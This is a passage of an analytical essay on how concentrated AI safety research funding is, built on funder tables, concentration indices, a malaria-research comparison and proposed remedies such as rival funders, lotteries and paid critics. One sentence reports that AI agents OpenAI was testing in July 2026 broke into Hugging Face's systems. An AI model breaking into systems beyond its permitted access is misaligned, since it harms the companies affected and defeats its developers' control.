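A fair test would select fields by how concentrated their funding was before anyone knew whether their main ideas were right, and then follow all of them. If the main ideas turned out to be wrong in 10% of fields with many funders and 20% of fields with a dominant one, the test would need about 200 fields of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There may not be 200 fields with a dominant funder. A more practical test would count individual claims, as Danchev and colleagues did, but would also record the funders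 of each paper.

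## How concentrated is the funding of AI safety research?

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing what the systems can do or training them to act as their developers intend. Foundations, AI companies and governments fund this work.

One funder supplies more than half of the foundation money for AI safety research. Its share of all spending, including what companies spend on their own research, is probably much lower, but a reliable figure for the companies is hard to find. Nobody knows yet whether the field's main ideas are right, so an observer can measure how concentrated its funding is without being influenced by how those ideas turned out.

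### The philanthropic funders

The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the most detailed public list of funders. Manifund runs a website where donors can pay for AI safety projects, so it also appears in the table as a small funder. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information, and the 2026 column is a forecast for the whole year. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

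| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
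| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| Concentration index | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.

AI safety philanthropy had an index of 0.54 in 2025, which is slightly more concentrated than a field with two equal funders. Two equal funders would give 0.50, and three would give 0.33. Malaria research, leaving out drug companies, had an index of 0.18 in 2007, when Kochi wrote his memo, and 0.24 in 2024. So AI safety philanthropy in 2025 was about three times as concentrated as malaria research was in 2007.

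Another way to compare the two fields is by how hard the largest funder would be to replace. Without Coefficient, the other foundations would have needed to give 3.6 times as much in 2025 to keep the total the same, and would need to give 2.2 times as much in 2026. Without the Gates Foundation, the governments and other charities funding malaria research in 2007 would have needed to give 1.5 times as much. On these figures, AI safety work that relies on philanthropy was a single-funder field in 2025, and in 2026 it is still closer to one than malaria research was.

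This comparison is a little unfair to AI safety, because only the malaria figures include government funding. Among philanthropies, the Gates Foundation was more dominant than Coefficient is, providing 83% of the philanthropic money for neglected-disease research in 2023. Malaria scientists could seek funding elsewhere mainly because public agencies such as the NIH also paid for research.

### What the $1 billion covers

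Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The $1 billion covers AI alone. Coefficient reports biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. Manifund's profile of Coefficient instead describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would also include pandemics.

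Two other Coefficient figures are also around $1 billion and are easy to confuse with this one. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion for all causes combined in 2025. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) concerns a separate $1 billion for global health charities.

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, is less reliable than its 2026 figure because Manifund added together two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of them for a general fund on catastrophic risks. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, which gives it a 69% share for 2025 and an index of 0.50. Its true share was probably slightly lower still, because the Astralis Foundation, which gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, has no figure for 2025.

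The billion also consists of promises, some of which run for several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three. Grantees will therefore receive less than $1 billion in 2026.

In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Only two other funders in the table expect to give more than that to the whole field in 2026.

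### Overlaps and guesses

Some money appears in the table twice, or is listed under one funder but came from another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute the money of one donor, Jaan Tallinn. In its main 2026 round, Moskovitz is contributing $29 million and Tallinn $34 million. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which several donors share a panel of evaluators. BlueDot Impact makes small grants of its own, but in 2025 it received $25.6 million from Coefficient to spend over three years.

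These overlaps barely change the result. If Moskovitz's $34 million comes on top of Coefficient's billion, he and Coefficient together account for 56% of the 2026 total. If the billion already includes it, Coefficient's share is 55%.

The forecasts for other funders affect Coefficient's share more. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. By November it had not published a list of these grants, and Manifund's figure of $250 million for the foundation in 2026 is an estimate. If the foundation gives nothing to AI safety that year, Coefficient's share rises to 62%.

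It is also uncertain how much Longview, which advises wealthy donors, will give. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put its 2026 giving at $350 million, but Manifund has since lowered the estimate to $200 million. With the earlier figure, Coefficient's share would be 50%. A reasonable range for Coefficient's 2026 share is therefore from 50% to a little over 60%.

The table covers only 13 funders, while Manifund's separate grants database covers more than 800. Most of the missing funders are small. The Future of Life Institute, one of the better-known ones, listed $7 million in grants for 2025. Including it would lower Coefficient's share that year by about one percentage point.

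Coefficient also influences money it does not hold. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by its staff, says that it advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give. There is no public figure for how much of their giving follows that advice. In a comment on the post, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (CG) wrote that some good organisations had funding gaps because they were trying to find funders other than Coefficient, and that "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money".

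In Manifund's table, giving by funders other than Coefficient rises more than fivefold, from $157 million in 2025 to $852 million in 2026, while Coefficient's giving grows about two and a half times. If the forecasts are roughly right, the field became much less concentrated in a single year, even though its main funder also gave more.

### Companies and governments

AI companies and governments also fund some outside research. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which sells AI training data, announced a $5 million fund. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In the United States, two government science agencies run AI Forge,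 which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each.

None of this comes close to filling the role that the NIH has in malaria research. If a fifth of Nvidia's commitment and all of the Alignment Project and the Mercor fund count towards 2026, they add roughly $90 million, and Coefficient's share falls only from 54% to 51%. An older industry safety fund appears to be winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, started it in 2023 with just over $10 million and has announced no new grantees since December 2025.

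The main unknown is how much companies and government institutes spend on their own safety staff and computing. Figures are hard to find, and the total is hard to define because some work, such as training a model to refuse requests for weapon designs, is both safety research and product improvement. The table therefore uses several possible amounts.

| Money counted for 2026 | Total | Coefficient's share |
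|---|---|---|
| Foundations only | $1.85 billion | 54% |
| Also the company and government grants above | $1.94 billion | 51% |
| Also $1 billion of in-house research (assumed) | $2.94 billion | 34% |
| Also $2 billion of in-house research (assumed) | $3.94 billion | 25% |
| Also $5 billion of in-house research (assumed) | $6.94 billion | 14% |

In-house spending of about $1.8 billion would bring Coefficient's share down to 27%, the Gates Foundation's share of malaria research in 2007. One company could spend that much. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million. Its costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year at that rate. If it spent 3% of that on safety research, it would exceed $1.8 billion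 even without counting spending by OpenAI, Google or a government. The 3% figure seems plausible, but it is a guess.

However, in-house budgets do little to help a researcher who wants to stay outside the companies. She cannot apply for Anthropic's internal money, just as a university malaria scientist could not apply for a drug company's. If she took a job there, her employer would be her only funder, and she would be working for one of the companies that outsiders are supposed to check. Counting company money makes the field look more varied, but it does not give researchers inside or outside the companies many more sources of funding.

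Whether to count the companies' spending on safety research depends on the question. It should be included when asking whether one foundation has shaped what all AI safety researchers believe, because the companies' staff don't need that foundation's grants. Company money should be left out when asking who is free to criticise the companies, and Coefficient still pays for about half of the remaining funding.

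Government institutes could in principle do some of this checking. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the British and American institutes had struggled to keep staff. He saw a large role for philanthropy until governments were ready to regulate. Coefficient is the main philanthropy in question, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

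### The money expected from AI shares

Coefficient's lead may not last, because people at the AI companies have become very rich and many have promised to give money away. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would amount to about $37 billion. Berger compared that annual sum to four or five Gates Foundations, though he said it was less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

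Most of that money would go to other causes, such as global health. But even 5% of it would give AI safety another $1.85 billion a year, as much as all the foundations in Manifund's table together expect to give in 2026. Coefficient's share would then halve to 27%, assuming that none of the new money went through Coefficient. Smith reports that Anthropic executives favour Coefficient and that people expect it to be one of the two main channels for the new money, so that assumption may well be wrong.

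The estimate depended on both companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still planning its listing when Smith published his interview with Berger in early September.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders face restrictions of up to a year. The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS notes in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till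 en boom för välgörenhet*. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives had managed to give away their fortunes.

### Would scrutiny depend on share prices?

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises an objection to this new money: the next donors' wealth will consist largely of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that organisations like Redwood Research examine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and another nonprofit, METR, to investigate. Coefficient had given Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November. For now, most of that money comes from a Facebook fortune.

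If those shares fall, the donors have less to give, and the investigators may lose funding. This could happen just when independent scrutiny is most needed, for example if an AI system caused a serious accident and investors sold their shares. Donors who still held shares would also lose money if a grantee published findings that alarmed investors.

Anthropic's first days on the market show how quickly this could happen. The shares opened at $111.50, well above the offer price of $83, and by the following Tuesday they were trading below $83. That is a fall of more than a quarter in five days. Every 1% off the offer price takes about $1.1 billion off the value of the founders' pledge, which is more than Coefficient's whole AI budget for 2026. (The pledge is a stock of wealth to give over many years, so the effect on any one year's grants would be much smaller.)

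AI safety lost a funder in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund closed after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that supplied its money. The fund had started that February. Many grantees had to return money.

The objection is weaker if the new fortunes are as large as Ransohoff expects. If they lost half their value, a 10% annual payout would still be about $18 billion, ten times what foundations expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Donors who cared about scrutiny could keep funding it and cut something else. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, there might also be less danger to investigate. A fall would be more worrying if the technology kept advancing while investors lost faith in the companies.

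When Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, they now donate the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. According to Manifund, they do this to keep their funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in companies the policy would affect. The rule doesn't protect Coefficient's wider plans from the markets. In July 2026 Coefficient wrote that much of the future funding it expected depended on "extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive.

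## What makes a field less dependent on one funder's judgement?

If people who made fortunes from AI shares give to AI safety, they will have to choose between giving through Coefficient Giving and building rivals to it. Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for large donors, argued in 2026 that they should build rivals, because two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice as big. Other proposals would leave the dominant funder in place and change how it makes decisions.

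### A second large funder

Of Lewars's two options, doubling Coefficient's expected giving for 2026 would raise the concentration index for AI safety philanthropy from 0.33 to 0.51, while adding a new funder of equal size would lower it to 0.26. Lewars himself asks a simpler question, whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder if that funder stopped giving. He thinks no one could for many of Coefficient's grantees. He also recalls strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, which suggests that some grantees tailor their work to Coefficient.

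A second funder mainly counteracts the first funder's selection of researchers. In the earlier example of believers and sceptics, funding half of the rejected researchers reduced the imbalance after three rounds to about 2 to 1, from 8 to 1. Researchers also have less reason to hide their doubts if they can get money elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving has itself provided some of the evidence for this. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admits that it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and says it was glad that a much smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for such research. It also reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. The same article offers advice to new donors, but a donor who simply follows it adds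 money to the field without adding a second opinion.

Lewars's main example is Warren Buffett, who in 2006 pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting a similar foundation of his own. Lewars calls the gift a cautionary tale, though many people praised Buffett for putting results before ego and avoiding the cost of a second staff. Lewars argues that a separate foundation would have brought in different views, and that Gates's own fortune could have covered everything the Gates Foundation has spent so far. Buffett has since left the foundation out of his legacy and, in 2026, out of his mid-year gifts.

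The example doesn't show that malaria scientists would have been better off, because a Buffett foundation might have ignored malaria and left them with the same dominant funder and possibly less money.

Lewars raises most of the objections to his plan himself, including that experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might hire them away from existing ones and end up with the same views. If two funders' errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as only about 1.1 independent funders (2 ÷ 1.8). Lewars answers that many capable people work outside the circles these funders usually hire from, and mentions 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. This answer works better for global health than for AI safety, because few aid workers could judge a technical AI safety proposal.

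He also concedes that new foundations would make weaker grants at first, and that two funders may unknowingly pay for the same project. He thinks the long-term benefits outweigh these drawbacks. He could benefit from the change himself, since he advises donors and manages a global health fund that could receive some of the money. He discloses this and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

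### More funders, more chances to make a harmful grant

Some projects do harm, such as publishing research that helps people build weapons. If several funders can each pay for a project alone, it goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic of them agrees to fund it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises even if every funder cares only about the common good.

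Suppose each of n funders has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them funds it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1, a single funder makes the mistake 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five funders makes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. More funders also make a good project less likely to go unfunded. The table assumes that each funder wrongly rejects a good project 30% of the time.

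| | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 30% |
| Two funders | 19% | 9% |
| Five funders | 41% | 0.2% |
| Fifteen funders | 79% | almost 0% |
| Five funders who follow a majority vote | 0.9% | 16% |

On these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from the second funder. Going from five to fifteen adds almost no benefit but raises the risk that one of them funds a harmful project. The right number depends on how common harmful projects are and how much harm they do. If the funders tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them brings less benefit and less risk.

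Lewars replies that AI money would create fewer than fifteen large funders, and that they could consult one another. The table suggests that having so few funders helps little unless they do. He also says that none of the remedies in the original paper gives the decision to one person. This is not quite right, because Bostrom and colleagues discuss a rule under which the tallest member of the group decides alone. The rule would lift the curse, but they think it has unattractive features and that few people would accept it.

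They take other remedies more seriously. Funders can share their evidence, vote, or each demand a better case before acting alone. In one version of their model, a lone funder should back any project with an estimated value above zero. With two funders, each should require an estimated value of at least 0.54 times the typical error in an estimate, and with four, at least the full typical error.

Five funders deciding by majority vote make both kinds of mistake in the table less often than a single funder does. But they also make one joint decision, so a critic whom the majority dislikes again has no other funder to apply to. It therefore makes sense for funders to coordinate closely on dangerous projects and much less on ordinary research, where a bad grant mostly wastes money.

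Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people who acted alone against their peers' views have often done good. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and nobody seems to have counted both.

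### Several judges inside one fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides decisions among several "recommenders". Each recommender estimates how much good each additional amount of money would do at each applicant. An algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, allocating some money each time according to that recommender's estimates (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The donor decides how much weight to give each recommender and can depart from the result.

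The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) states that the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This keeps minority views from being lost in an average. Recommenders who object to a grant can have it marked in the published list.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders, six in a main track and three each in tracks concerned with freedom and fairness. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants, 33 of which got money from only one track. PIBBSS, a nonprofit, got $12,000 from the main track and $1,002,000 from the freedom track. If the main track had been the only one, PIBBSS would probably have received very little.

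However, the recommenders all evaluate charities according to the charitable goals of the donor, Jaan Tallinn, as Zvi explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. A group that rejects those goals gains little from having twelve judges. But in 2025 the fund began offering to match outside donations to some applicants, partly to make them less dependent on its own grants.

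The process is also slow and takes a lot of work. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a recommender in the 2026 round, says that the work took far more than the promised 30 hours and that many recommenders lacked experience. Applicants wait five months for a decision. Some recommenders entered numbers that didn't match their views, and the process made it hard to coordinate with other funders. The head of the company that runs the process replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that a faster scheme had approved over $8 million in April and May. The recommender still thought the fund probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

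It is less clear whether one person's enthusiasm is a good guide to quality. Some research funders have tried a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang ranked the papers in several ways and compared how often other researchers later cited the top papers in each ranking.

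Papers that one reviewer had rated much higher than the other reviewers did performed about as well as papers chosen by lottery. Papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than those single-reviewer favourites, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 11 points. So a funder that wants more citations should usually choose the next-highest papers on the panel's list.

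But no reviewer in Wang's data used a real golden ticket, and Wang could find no citation record for about three in ten of the rejected papers. Wang also measured average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs. Citations are a particularly poor measure of whether a method protects dissent, since researchers may neglect a paper because it challenges what they believe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses both approaches. In 2025 it allocated about a tenth of its money using a simulated recommender based on the average of everyone's views.

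### Paying for critics and replications

A funder can pay people to look for mistakes in the work it supports, by repeating important studies or making the case against a popular assumption. This is the most direct remedy for correlated judgement, provided the critics use different methods and data. A former colleague who repeats a study with the same method may only repeat its error.

Trials of paid criticism are hard to find. The Gates Foundation paid for the study that reported the failure of its teacher evaluation programme, which is encouraging, but that study evaluated a finished programme. A critic who questions a funder's strategy while the funder is still committed to it may be less welcome.

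The recommender's public attack on the Survival and Flourishing Fund is also encouraging. One reader could not remember another grantmaker publicly criticising their own foundation. But another reader suggested a private note might have been better because the post would damage the fund's reputation. A second recommender endorsed the criticism but was holding back their main concern because the fund had suggested waiting until it settled a policy in September. The delay may have been reasonable, since the policy wasn't final, but a critic who hopes to work with a fund again may find such a suggestion hard to refuse.

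Paid critics need protection from the same pressure. A funder can set the fee and guarantee the right to publish before the work starts, and let someone who had no part in the original grant choose the critic. The IPTi researchers' joint office with WHO lacked that separation. Money is a smaller obstacle than finding qualified critics, who are often busy with their own research. Two per cent of Coefficient's expected 2026 budget would be $20 million, as much as Schmidt Sciences expects to give to the whole field.

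### Long, unrestricted grants

Researchers who have money for several years, and may spend it as they think best, can criticise their funder without immediately risking their jobs. They also face fewer rounds of selection. In the example of believers and sceptics, the ratio reaches 8 to 1 after six years if the funder renews grants every two years, but only 2 to 1 if grants last six years, because the funder then selects once.

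The best evidence concerns the quality of research, not whether people speak freely. Wang cites a 2011 study of academic life scientists by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, which examined a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period, as the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work. Wang also cites a 2025 study which suggests that NIH reviewers mark down scientists who change direction when they apply to renew a grant. With longer grants, scientists would face such reviews less often.

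But a long grant ties up money that newcomers could have used, and the funder has to keep supporting projects it chose badly. It also protects only people who already have a grant, so the funder's first choice matters more. The protection is temporary too, because a researcher in the final year of a six-year grant has the same reason to please the funder as one on an annual grant.

### Partial lotteries

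In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Funders in several countries use this method, including the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The funder still decides which proposals are good enough to enter the draw, but it cannot choose its favourites among them.

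Reviewers' choices already involve a good deal of chance. In an Australian study that Wang describes, 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out on funding with different reviewers. Only 9% of all applications would have been funded every time.

The British Academy has been trialling a partial lottery for its small research grants in the humanities and social sciences since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass its quality check and enter the draw. Applications have risen by about 70%, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 11% of awards before the change and 17% afterwards.

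Their share of applications rose by the same six points, from 13% to 19%, so most of the gain probably came from a change in who applied, not from the draw itself. The trial had no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the lottery's effect from other changes over those years. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know how the research turned out.

The trial measures who gets the money but doesn't measure whether their ideas differ more. A lottery would reduce selection by opinion only if the quality check let dissenters through. Suppose believers and sceptics start in equal numbers. If believers are twice as likely to pass the check at each renewal, the draw preserves that advantage, and the ratio after three rounds is still 8 to 1. A looser check that passes 90% of believers and 75% of sceptics would bring the ratio down to 1.7 to 1.

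With a looser check, more weak proposals win funding. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* points out that even an ordinary partial lottery can fund a proposal and reject one that is clearly better. Wang cites a suggestion to limit the draw to applications near the cut-off, which reviewers can't reliably tell apart. That would reject fewer good proposals, but it would do little for a dissenter whose application reviewers put well below the cut-off.

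### Would donors from AI companies judge separately?

Lewars thinks only Anthropic's founders, Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation could match the resources behind Coefficient. If each of Anthropic's seven founders set up a foundation, AI safety would have seven new funders, but they built a company together and presumably agree on many things, including that developing advanced AI is acceptable if done carefully. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the seven would count as only 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 independent funders.

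These donors' independence would depend on the question. Someone whose wealth is in Anthropic shares has no financial reason to protect OpenAI and might gladly fund an investigation of it. The OpenAI Foundation could likewise fund an investigation of Anthropic. But both have an interest in rejecting a proposal to study whether governments should halt the development of advanced AI. On that question, a donor whose money came from Facebook may be more independent than any of the new donors.

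The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported a joint fund with several philanthropists, including Tallinn. Pooling money this way prevents double funding, but an applicant the fund rejects loses the chance of money from every contributor at once. If donors gave through Coefficient, the effect would be the same on a much larger scale.

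Most of the new donors have no record of grants yet, so nobody can measure how similar their decisions would be. Once they start making grants, researchers could compare their decisions on applicants who approach more than one of them. If the donors judge independently, some groups that one donor rejects should get money from another, including groups that criticise the companies the money came from.
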